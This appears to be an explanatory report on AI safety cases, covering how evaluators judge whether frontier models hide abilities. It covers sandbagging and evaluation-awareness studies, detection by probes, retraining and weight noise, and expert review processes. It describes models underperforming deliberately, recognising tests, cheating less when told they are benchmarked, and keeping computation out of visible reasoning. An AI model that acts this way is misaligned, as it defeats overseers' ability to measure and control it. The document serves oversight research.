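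Three cases are also very few. If the next gap is drawn from the same distribution as the earlier ones, each of the four is equally likely to be the largest, so there is a 1 in 4 chance that the next gap will exceed 22, the largest so far. To reduce the chance of a new record to 1 in 20, the developer would need 19 earlier cases, and it would probably have to pool results with other companies to get them. Even then, the old gaps could understate the next one, since newer models have been gaining more from extra computation.

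### A safety margin and an expiry date

There is a good case for accepting some judgment here. No test can try every future technique, and refusing to rely on any judgment would mean treating every model as dangerous, however low its scores. A safety margin allows for mistakes in that judgment, much as aircraft manufacturers design more conservatively when they can't validate a critical assumption. An expiry date limits how much can change before someone has to review the judgment.

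METR used a similar margin in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It concluded that further development would pose low risk even if its measure of ability rose steeply for another six months, but warned that it couldn't rule out a break in the trend, such as one caused by a new algorithm. METR also relied partly on what OpenAI told it about elicitation, so the evidence for the margin wasn't entirely independent.

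A developer should also name events that would end the judgment early, such as an outside team beating the testers' score by half the margin. Enthusiasts often publish better results on ordinary coding tasks, and these could reveal a mistake in the judgment before anyone uses the same technique in an attack. When the judgment expires, the developer can repeat the tests with the latest tools, or assume the model has the ability and strengthen its safeguards. An expiry date offers little protection once the model's weights are public.

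The strongest objection is that nobody knows how large the margin should be. The measured gaps range from almost nothing to nearly 30 points, depending on the task, the model and how hard the first testers tried. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly. But none of the 12 companies whose safety policies they reviewed scored even 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. A company that hasn't decided how often its margin may fail has no principled way to choose the margin's size.

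A company could even wait until it sees the score, then choose a margin that lets it release the model. It can avoid this by fixing the margin before testing starts and explaining how it relates to past gaps. The margin could still be wrong, but later results could reveal that.

The objection is most serious in cybersecurity, where scores are still rising at the largest budgets in AISI's tests, so any margin would be a guess added to an incomplete measurement. It is less serious when scores have leveled off, a second team has found nothing more, and the threshold is several times further away than the largest past gap. But past gaps are a poor guide if the new model, unlike the older ones, deliberately held back during testing. A developer that can't justify a margin should assume that the model has the dangerous ability and base its safety argument on its safeguards instead.

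## Judging whether a model is hiding its ability

The fourth claim in the blackout example is that the model did not hold back during its tests. If it did, every measurement of its ability could be too low, including a score that seemed to have leveled off. A model that stays at 30 points no matter how much computing power it gets may be unable to do better, or it may be stopping there on purpose.

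A model may score low because it is deliberately underperforming, or sandbagging, but testers can more easily check for most other explanations.

| Reason for the low score | What happens | How testers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of ability | The model tries and fails | More effort and further training barely help |
| Weak elicitation | The model lacks tools, time or a good prompt | Better tools or a larger budget raise the score |
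| Refusal | The model or a safeguard declines the task | Read the logs and test a version without safeguards |
| Random failure | The model succeeds on some attempts and fails on others | Repeat the test many times |
| Sandbagging | The model fails at something it can do | Train it on correct examples, or change what it is told about the consequences |

Refusals are the easiest to recognize, but testers can still miscount them. When a safeguard blocked a request to Claude Fable 5, most outside evaluators received no answer. They could retry the request on an older model or score the task as a failure, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

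Sandbagging is harder to establish because testers have to measure it against the model's real ability, which they may not know (*Propensities Please*, 2026). A model can also sandbag without planning to. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) warns that a developer who tries to remove a dangerous ability could accidentally teach the model only not to show it. The safety case would then be as wrong as if the model had sandbagged on purpose.

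### Why experience with a model can mislead

If an AI model underperforms only when a test has consequences, an expert won't discover this by watching it perform well on ordinary tasks, even for months. By contrast, an engineer who has inspected pumps for twenty years can recognize a failing one by its sound, because a pump makes the same noise whether or not an inspector is there.

The argument against relying on expert judgment here has four premises:

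1. Most of the evidence about whether a model is holding back is the model's own behavior.
2. In a test, a model that holds back can behave just like one that lacks the ability.
3. Experts have had little chance to learn the difference, because nobody tells them afterward which models fooled them.
4. If they are wrong, they may not find out until someone uses the hidden ability to do harm.

If all four are true, an expert's impression that a model is doing its best is worth very little.

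The first premise is true of ordinary tests, but a developer can also examine the model's internal activity and training records. The second stops being true if the developer trains the model further and the score jumps. The third is that experts lack practice, but they can get some by studying models that researchers have deliberately trained to underperform. The fourth is about right for dangerous abilities but too pessimistic about harmless ones, which users may discover by chance. So the argument is convincing against judgments based on watching a model, but weaker against those based on experiments.

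### Could the model be too weak to hide anything?

A model needs skill to sandbag, or deliberately hold back on tests, without anyone noticing. It has to recognize which tests matter, underperform consistently, and give no sign of it in its written reasoning. If it can't do all three, the developer can rule out successful sandbagging without judging the model's intentions.

Anthropic (2025) used a similar argument for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic was "moderately confident" that the model couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage while avoiding detection. METR (2025) thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests wouldn't make obvious. But METR considered this unlikely, partly because the model's capabilities were limited.

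Consistency is probably the hardest part for a weak model. Suppose a model that is holding back makes a revealing slip on 1% of attempts, and the slips are independent. Its chance of getting through 500 attempts without one is less than 1%:

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007

A model that slips only once in 10,000 attempts would complete 500 attempts without a slip about 95% of the time, so the reply is weaker the less often a model slips. It also assumes that testers would notice a slip, and they can't read everything a model does. Upstox, a trading platform that also publishes news, reported that Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that Claude Opus 4.6 can do some computation outside its visible reasoning.

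A developer that uses this reply needs evidence about each of the abilities involved, because a model that is bad at one may be good at another. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that skill at spotting a test doesn't predict whether a model will act on what it noticed, or whether it can control that awareness. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview covered opaque reasoning, secret keeping, and careful and decisive action under separate headings.

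Evidence from a test of secret keeping can also be circular. A model that was very good at hiding its abilities could hide that ability too, so a low score could come from either a very weak model or a very strong one. Results from earlier models help to distinguish the two cases. If the last five models improved gradually from hopeless to mediocre and the sixth also scores as mediocre, the score is probably right, because otherwise the sixth model would have had to become excellent in one generation and hide the whole improvement. The developer can also train the model to do well on the test and see how much its score improves.

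Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro depended on this type of argument, because it used tests to show that the model lacked the stealth or the awareness to scheme. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind gave "no proof of absence of sandbagging". No developer could provide such proof, but the objection is serious because a model stealthy enough to fail the stealth tests on purpose would have looked safe. The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini didn't reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack such stealth in real use.

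Even good evidence that a model is weak goes out of date quickly. DeepMind set its alert thresholds so that if one model stayed below them, it could assume that no model developed before the next regular round of tests would reach the dangerous level. The reviewers point out that developers are improving some of the same abilities, because a model that understands its situation is more useful. They want a safety case to specify what observed behavior would invalidate it. The argument should probably expire with every new model, and sooner if the developer trains the current model further, gives it new tools or memory, or sees it complete a covert task that it used to fail.

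### How Anthropic's wording has changed

Anthropic has become more cautious about this claim as its models have improved. One of the main claims in its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 was titled "Inability to undermine the alignment assessment". In July, Anthropic wrote that the "observed covert capabilities" of Claude Opus 5 did not reduce its confidence relative to earlier models. In its August risk report, Anthropic's corresponding claim was that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". It listed as a limitation that these capabilities might be stronger than it believed, or might change suddenly with scale.

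In September, Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 "did not find any instances of sandbagging". Anthropic also ranked the model among the most capable it had tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks without detection, and took this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor. That makes the first finding less reassuring, because finding no sandbagging is useful evidence only if the monitoring would probably have caught it. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, but it attributes the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, not to sandbagging.

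METR, an outside evaluator, had raised a related concern in March in its review of the *Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026). It disagreed with the report mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, which tests how a model is inclined to behave. METR thought the results might be weaker than they looked because the model may have recognized the tests. It also noted some mild misaligned behavior that the assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more.

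METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible, partly because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of ability. This public use is useful evidence about sandbagging, because if the model had been hiding an ability that people wanted, some users would probably have found it. It is much less useful for abilities that safeguards stop the public from using, such as help with weapons.

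### An experiment with known answers

A developer that can't show its model is too weak to hide its abilities has to look for signs that it is hiding them. To measure how well people can do this, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know about. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, arranged a game between two teams. One team prepared five models, trained two of them to underperform on some tests, and confirmed that these two still had the abilities they weren't showing. The other team, the auditors, had to work out which models were underperforming and on which tests.

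The auditors had 160 person-hours for the first stage. In the second stage they had another 80 and could also train the models. At the end of each stage, they gave the probability that each model was underperforming:

| Model | The truth | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Normal | 92% | 92% |
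| Maple | Normal | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Normal | 95% | 95% |

In the first stage, the auditors relied mainly on reading the models' answers and trying different prompts. They were right about only one model, Oak. They wrote that they were "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two models they were supposed to catch.

The people judging the models were most suspicious of Yew, although it was a copy of a small model they already knew was harmless, padded to look larger. They expected more from a larger model, so Yew's ordinary mistakes seemed deliberate. An AI tool that helped them read the answers made similar errors, such as flagging Baobab's score of 49.9% on a science test as suspicious partly because it was so close to 50%.

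The auditors got two models right in the second stage, but they would have got three right by calling every model normal. Their probabilities may be exaggerated, because to win they had to give underperforming models at least a 90% chance of underperforming and the others at most 50%. In an easier trial round, they caught one of two underperforming models by reading its answers, became moderately suspicious of the other, and raised no false alarms. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate reliable error rates from one team of auditors and ten models in total.

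### What further training can show

The auditors' most successful method was to train a model repeatedly on a single correct example of a task and then test it again. Cedar improved so much that they became almost certain it had been underperforming.

They missed Oak because they ran out of time to train it on a hacking puzzle. Training it on other tasks hadn't improved its hacking, which made them less suspicious. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single hacking example would have raised Oak's score on the puzzles by about 35 percentage points.

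Training also raised the scores of models that were not hiding any ability. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, and the small model that the auditors trusted gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe, because their opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves from the example. Oak was hiding ability, but that ability was worth only about 13 points, so the rest of its improvement was presumably ordinary learning.

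So a higher score after training shows that a model can do better, but not that it was holding back before. That may be enough for the fourth claim. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train away any possible sandbagging without first proving that it exists. The developer can then compare the higher score with its threshold, whatever caused the improvement.

This approach needs correct examples, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research. In the game, training models to stop refusing requests removed refusals but did not recover hidden abilities. Hidden ability may also be easier to recover in models that researchers have trained to underperform than in a model that underperforms for its own reasons. Training on the right task recovered the full ability of both underperforming models, but a method that works on only 22% of such models would succeed on both about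 one time in twenty.

A developer should still try to find out whether the model was sandbagging. If it was, the developer has reason to doubt the model's other test results.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier that checks a model's internal activity for a pattern. The auditors trained their probes to distinguish a model told to be honest from one told to be dishonest. In the first stage, these probes gave Cedar high deception scores on many tasks. This was some of the auditors' best evidence, but they didn't trust it enough to rely on it.

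They had reason to be cautious, because the probes couldn't detect Oak's underperformance and a harmless quirk in Baobab's writing style set them off. Maple looked suspicious only because the auditors had compared it with a small set of ordinary conversations, and it no longer did when they used a larger set. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites later work by Natarajan and colleagues in which probes performed differently from model to model and generalized poorly across types of deception.

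Another method adds random noise to the model's weights, which can sometimes disrupt whatever is making the model underperform. After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried different amounts of noise and recorded the best score. It averaged 9.4% above the original on tasks where the models were underperforming and 3.8% above it where they weren't. The results overlapped too much to identify individual cases of underperformance. The gains were also much smaller than in models that researchers had instructed to do badly, where scores roughly doubled.

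Neuropsychologists have a simpler test for patients who may be faking a memory problem. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who is guessing should get about 25 right, and will get 17 or fewer only about 4% of the time. A patient who scores far below 25 probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. According to *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), this test didn't work on small language models told to underperform, because they tended to favor certain positions in the list of options instead of avoiding the correct answer. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) proposes using answer positions to detect underperformance, but warns against relying on them alone without further validation.

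### Whether models recognize tests

A model can't hold back specifically in tests unless it can tell them from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 746 conversations, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, asking questions such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means the model rates a randomly chosen test conversation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one about 89% of the time. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors.

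These scores depend on how the researchers ask. Using the same questions for every model, instead of choosing the best ones for each, lowered some scores by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they assume the models answer honestly, and nobody has tested that assumption. A model could sandbag on this test too, by answering as if it were unaware.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested is less informative, because it can recognize a test without mentioning it. Even so, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models.

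Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity to make it behave in a test as it did with real users. A developer has access to the model's internals, so it could use that technique as another check.

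Anthropic has tried to measure how often awareness of a test affects its models' choices. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that an AI judge found such an effect in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction. This is a fair criticism, because a model that becomes slightly more polite in a test is much less worrying than one that conceals an ability. The figures also come from audits of behavior, so they don't show how often the model would underperform on a test of ability.

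A simple experiment can directly measure how a model's behavior changes when it is told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured how often models cheat on a task designed to tempt them, with and without a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With the sentence added, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% of attempts to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one task and measures cheating rather than ability.

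A developer could use the same design to test for dangerous abilities, giving a model equivalent questions with and without a notice that a high score would lead to restrictions. A clearly lower score with the notice would be strong evidence of sandbagging. If the score didn't drop, that would be only mildly reassuring, because the model might recognize both versions as tests.

One outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize that it was being evaluated. This was a good use of judgment, since the evaluator decided that the evidence couldn't support a conclusion in either direction.

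### Which judgments are acceptable

None of these detectors is good enough to settle the fourth claim alone, so someone has to decide how much weight to give each one. Suppose experts initially think there is a 5% chance that a model is sandbagging. They have two checks, and each catches 80% of sandbagging models and wrongly flags 20% of the others.

| Result | Probability of sandbagging |
|---|---|
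| Both checks find nothing and their errors are independent | 0.3% |
| Both find nothing, but the second always gives the same result as the first | 1.3% |
| One raises an alarm, the other finds nothing, and their errors are independent | 5% |
| The only check they run raises an alarm | 17% |

The first two results differ by a factor of four, and the experts have to judge which is closer to the truth. They may have good grounds for their answer. For example, a probe and a training experiment fail for different reasons, while two ways of reading the same transcripts probably share many mistakes. Experts also have to judge whether error rates from deliberately trained models apply to the model they are assessing. The last row shows that most alarms are false with these numbers, so an alarm shouldn't automatically lead to an accusation.

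A bare statement that the model seems honest is not acceptable, because it doesn't show how often the same experts would say this about a sandbagging model. A team's long experience with its own model is not a good enough reason either, since AISI's auditors were confident in Cedar after 160 hours of work. The model's assurance that it did its best is also not enough, because a sandbagging model could just as easily say the same.

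Experts can also weigh good evidence badly. The auditors had a probe that pointed to Cedar, but they gave more weight to transcripts and prompts that misled them. A developer can reduce this risk by testing its detectors on models with known hidden abilities, and by deciding how much each detector will count before it sees the new model's results. It should also decide in advance what to do if only one detector flags the model.

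## How the remaining judgment is recorded and reviewed

A developer that decides in advance how to treat conflicting results should write the decision down so that others can later check whether it kept to the plan. It should also record residual judgment, the judgment an argument still depends on after all feasible tests and analyses. People tend to misremember what they believed once they know how things turned out, so a record made at the time is more reliable than an interview a year later.

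### The judgment record

There is no standard form for recording expert judgments about AI. American nuclear guidance covers most of what such a form would need, since it asks organizers to publish each expert's name, answers, reasons and disagreements. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) suggests further headings for the person who evaluates a safety case. The evaluator should finish with a "sentencing statement", which declares that the system is safe, that it is unsafe, or that the case is insufficient to tell. (Engineers "sentence" a risk when they decide what to do about it.) The evaluator should also explain which doubts they explored, what evidence could have proved them wrong, and how they dealt with their own biases.

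Together these suggest a record with eight entries. The example below fills them in for the claim that testing brought out a model's full ability. It uses the invented hacking test from earlier, on which the model scored 30 and the threshold for concern was 50.

| Entry | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Question | Could a criminal group with five programmers and $100,000 raise this model's score from 30 to 50 or more within six months of release? |
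| Who answered, and their interests | Five named people: three of the developer's testers, who own shares in the company, and two outside security specialists on a fixed fee |
| Evidence they saw | Logs of every attempt, scores at budgets up to 50 million tokens, results with three scaffolds, and an outside team's score of 29. They did not see the training records |
| Reasons | Better tools will probably add about 10 points. For three older models, the gaps after six months were 5, 8 and 22 points |
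| Confidence | Each person's estimate of the chance that the score reaches 50: 3%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 30% |
| Dissent | The outside specialist who answered 30% points out that the gap of 22 came from a scaffold nobody had expected, and that this could happen again |
| What would change the answer | Anyone scoring 40 or more, or any sign that the model held back |
| Expiry | Six months after release, or as soon as the developer trains the model further or gives it new tools |

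The five answers average 10.6%, but the median is 5%. If the developer had decided to accept a chance of up to 10%, the claim would pass by the median and fail by the average, so the developer has to choose the measure before anyone answers. A reader can also see that the three employees gave the three lowest answers. Five people are too few to prove that the shares influenced anyone, but a reviewer would know to question the employees first.

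The evidence entry should include what the experts were told about the model and could not check. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reproduces a useful checklist for this. METR asked Anthropic to confirm, for instance, that METR's access was good enough to match the best performance anyone inside the company had seen, and that the model had no known abilities that appeared only with tools or settings Anthropic had not shared with METR. A developer could attach its answers to the record, and an employee who knew an answer was wrong could then object.

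### How Assurance 2.0 handles doubt

Recording dissent is of little use if the developer can note the objection and carry on. Assurance 2.0, the method Barrett and colleagues used to review Google DeepMind's safety case, has the stricter aim that nobody overlooks or leaves unresolved any credible doubt that could change the decision.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes a process in which anyone can attach a doubt, even one as vague as "I think there is something wrong here", to any part of a safety case. Someone then has to investigate the doubt and either dismiss it or sharpen it into a defeater, a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient.

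In the hacking example, a reviewer might suspect that the testers missed a good scaffold. A more specific doubt would be that a scaffold published last month by a security company raises the score above 50. The testers try that scaffold. If the score reaches only 33, they have refuted the defeater, but they keep it on file so that the next person with the same doubt can find the answer. If the score reaches 52, the developer has to change the argument or the system. The developer may leave a confirmed flaw unfixed only if it is small enough.

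Until someone resolves the defeater, the claim counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, including the claim that the system is safe. Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro would have failed under this rule, because DeepMind listed objections it had not resolved and kept its conclusion.

Even a confirmed defeater usually shows that a claim is unsupported rather than false. If a reviewer shows that a test was too easy to reveal a dangerous ability, the model may still lack that ability, but the developer no longer has good reason to think so.

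Developers naturally look for evidence that their system is safe, so the method also encourages people to argue the opposite. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby's manifesto for the method, calls a safety case for the claim that the system is not safe a counter-case. The manifesto also ties confidence to the number and severity of the defeaters that people have considered and dealt with. Severity should count for much more than number, since a developer could easily refute a hundred weak ones without addressing the most serious one.

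### Doubts nobody can remove

Some doubts remain after any amount of investigation, and Bloomfield and Rushby sort them by where they arise. There may be a gap in the argument, as when engineers design a system to survive two faults and it meets three. The evidence may be wrong, perhaps because tired reviewers dismissed a genuine warning. Or a sound step of reasoning may not apply to this particular system. Software can check that the parts of the argument fit together, so they leave that kind of error out. This gives an upper limit on the chance that the main claim is false:

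P(claim is false) ≤ P(gap in the argument) + P(faulty evidence) + P(misapplied step)

If experts put the chances that these three doubts are correct at 2%, 3% and 1%, the chance that the claim is false is at most 6%. The claim can be false only if at least one of the doubts is correct, and the chance of that can't be more than the sum of the three. This holds even if the doubts are connected, but it covers only the doubts that someone has thought of.

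For AI, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* adds doubts about the outside world, which the developer can't control, such as how people will use the model after release. Monitoring can reduce these doubts a little, though usually after the events have happened.

Bloomfield and Rushby then grade each doubt:

- A **significant** doubt is too risky by itself. The developer has to remove it or reduce it.
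- A **minor** doubt is tolerable alone, but many of them could add up. Ten might be acceptable and a hundred not.
- **Negligible** doubts are tolerable even all together.

The only doubts that may remain at the end are negligible ones and a manageable number of minor ones. The sample record would probably fail this standard, because even a 5% chance that criminals could bring the model up to the threshold seems significant if the result might be a blackout. Instead of accepting that doubt, the developer would need safeguards that still worked if the experts were wrong. The standard is demanding, but it seems right for harm on this scale.

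Somebody still has to judge how risky each doubt is and where the threshold lies. For now, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest "best-efforts expert review" for both. They also warn of a deeper problem with AI, which is that models that learn from data may not have the kind of structure in which engineers could find reasons why they are safe. Engineers writing a safety case for a finished product have to discover such reasons, and with a conventional design they can usually find them in how it works. As an alternative, Bloomfield and Rushby mention building the larger system so that it needs little or no trust in the model.

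### How one outside team reviewed a safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* is one of the few detailed accounts by outsiders of how to review an AI safety case, and it reports how much time the review took. Six people each spent about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total, on a single round of comments. Even if they had worked full time and divided the work perfectly, they would have needed about three weeks. A developer in a hurry might find even that slow, and a real review would probably take several rounds.

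The reviewers began by reading the safety case separately and writing down their concerns. They then worked out what the system was, how it might cause severe harm, how strong the evidence was, and how the opposite conclusion might be argued. Their main advice is that a reviewer should list the routes to harm, judge how serious they are and pick out the weakest parts of the argument before reading what the developer wrote on each, because people find it harder to notice what a list leaves out once they have read it. They similarly advise each member of a team to reach a view before the group discussion.

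Some steps were clearly worth the time. The search for counterexamples turned up the CrowdStrike outage, which undermined a central premise. Two reviewers each took half of the argument, looked for defeaters in every step, and then criticized each other's work.

The team also wrote three counter-cases. In the first, they argued that DeepMind's tests couldn't show the absence of a dangerous ability. In the second, they criticized the reliance on human oversight, partly because a model can produce more work than people can realistically check. In the third, they argued that testing a product is never enough without also examining the organization that made it. Aviation, nuclear power and medical devices all require both. Inspectors in those industries would want to know whether the people running the tests were competent and free to report bad news, which benchmark scores don't measure.

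When the team formally weighed the evidence, many pieces overlapped and the probabilities were highly subjective, so it reported only verbal grades such as "weak" and "moderate". It didn't assess overall confidence because it saw little point in doing so while the argument still had unresolved defeaters.

The reviewers spent much of their effort reconstructing documents that the developer should have supplied, such as a description of the system and an analysis of the risks. They say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material. A developer can therefore speed up a review considerably by supplying these documents at the start and staying in close contact with the reviewers.

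Robin Bloomfield, who helped to invent Assurance 2.0, was also one of the reviewers, and no other team reviewed the same safety case without the method. The exercise is good evidence that a determined search by outsiders finds serious problems, but it can't show how much of that success came from Assurance 2.0 and how much from having six capable reviewers with enough time.

### The Nimrod: three organizations and an open hazard

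Outside review can also fail completely, as it did with the RAF's Nimrod aircraft. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry into the loss of one over Afghanistan, found that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the analysis. A project team at the Ministry of Defence, the customer, completed the last phase. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the independent advisor. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a reprint of the inquiry's summary, reports that BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot pipe that later ignited the fuel, was in both groups.

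At meetings in 2004, BAE's representatives gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much was unfinished. The project team signed it off without reading the reports carefully. QinetiQ signed it off without reading any of them, and had sent someone inadequately briefed to the crucial meeting. The project team later went through the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". In November 2004 a hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod, which should have alerted everyone. Haddon-Cave recalled in his 2017 speech that the handover took place during a slide presentation on a warm afternoon.

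BAE's own paperwork showed that nobody had finished assessing H73. The process failed because people could sign without reading, and each signature made the next person more comfortable. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, a single open defeater would have kept the case from closing.

Signers should therefore record what they read, which open items they accepted, and why. Keeping the documents short enough to read also helps. Haddon-Cave complained that consultants padded safety cases to justify their invoices and give the documents a "thud factor". He wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety, and he wanted the people who flew and maintained the aircraft to help write them. Hardly anyone at the Nimrod's home base knew that its safety case existed.

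Audits didn't catch such problems because auditors tended to check whether people had followed the process, not whether the argument was good. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, also warns against the comfort of consensus. He prefers a "Mr Awkward at the back of the room" who keeps asking people to explain and prove what they say. An AI developer could give a named person that job and record their objections even when everybody else disagrees.

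### What reviewers of AI companies can see and publish

METR's October 2025 review was an early test of whether an outsider could do better with an AI company. It covered Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage the company or its customers. METR received unredacted drafts, a critique by Anthropic's own staff, and written and spoken answers to its questions. The review began in August and took ten weeks. By the time it ended, the public had been using Opus 4 for five months.

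METR's questions led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic had first stated that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. This matters because a model might learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning if training punishes them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. METR's list of issues shrank from 23 in an earlier version to 12 in the final one, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them.

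METR also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's checklist answers, to see whether their accounts matched. By publication it had interviewed only one. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is a very limited check. METR couldn't verify Anthropic's estimate of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It had to leave the checklist answers out of its public review, and Anthropic checked the text for confidential information before publication but changed nothing.

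When a review improves a report, readers see only the corrected version and can't tell how good the original was. In March 2026, METR solved this minor problem by publishing two reviews of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, one for each version it had received, and recommending the review of the earlier version.

Arrangements have changed quickly since then. Anthropic's rewritten safety policy calls for outside experts with no major conflicts of interest to review some risk reports with few or no redactions. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff now have access similar to an employee's. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which names four organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

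| Arrangement | Access | Company's control over the text | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review for Anthropic, October 2025 | Unredacted drafts, internal documents, written answers, one formal staff interview | Anthropic reviewed the text for confidential information | METR published its review but not Anthropic's checklist answers |
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | A version of the model with its unedited reasoning | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text | METR published after approval |
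| Anthropic and METR, since October 2026 | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Anthropic has no veto |
| OpenAI's four assessors, since November 2026 | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |

Removing the company's veto over publication is probably the most valuable change. If a company can block unfavorable reviews, the public sees only favorable ones and can't learn much from them. The scope of the review matters nearly as much, because an assessor who is free to publish anything may still not be allowed to examine what matters. Delays can also do harm when a model is already in use.

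### How independent are the reviewers?

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because bank examiners have legal powers and the bank can't remove them, while METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it. An evaluator that needs a company's goodwill to keep its access has a reason to be lenient, even if the company doesn't pay it.

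Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) made a similar criticism in *Frontier AI Auditing* in January, before the newest agreements. They wrote that developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that used private information, usually under contracts the public never sees. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a friendly auditor. They also call urgently for payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and for a separate body to audit the auditors.

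The paper proposes four levels of assurance and places the best practice at the time of writing at the lowest. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organizations would gain if auditing grew, though stricter rules on independence would also apply to them.

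### Publish the evidence or trust an auditor?

A reviewer with perfect access and independence could still judge badly. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, therefore argues that outsiders should see as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" safety claims, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to prove or disprove. In her view, outside investigators would do more good by producing evidence, much as scientists do. Readers would still have to trust investigators not to lie, but they wouldn't have to trust their judgment on hard scientific questions.

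She expects three benefits. Companies could copy safety methods that work elsewhere, since legal and social barriers make it hard for competitors to share details privately. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could join the debate about safety standards. The public could also judge the evaluators, because a report that includes its evidence makes it much easier to tell a tough investigator from a friendly one.

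Brundage and colleagues think publication alone isn't enough, because many of the important details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. They would rather give independent experts deep access under strict confidentiality and have them publish a conclusion that others can rely on, as financial auditors do. The public might get a summary, while company boards, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report.

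The two positions overlap, and differ mainly on how much a reader should have to take on trust. Cotra accepts that some redactions are necessary, and says METR withheld its prompts and code when it published its investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to publish their reasoning along with their conclusions.

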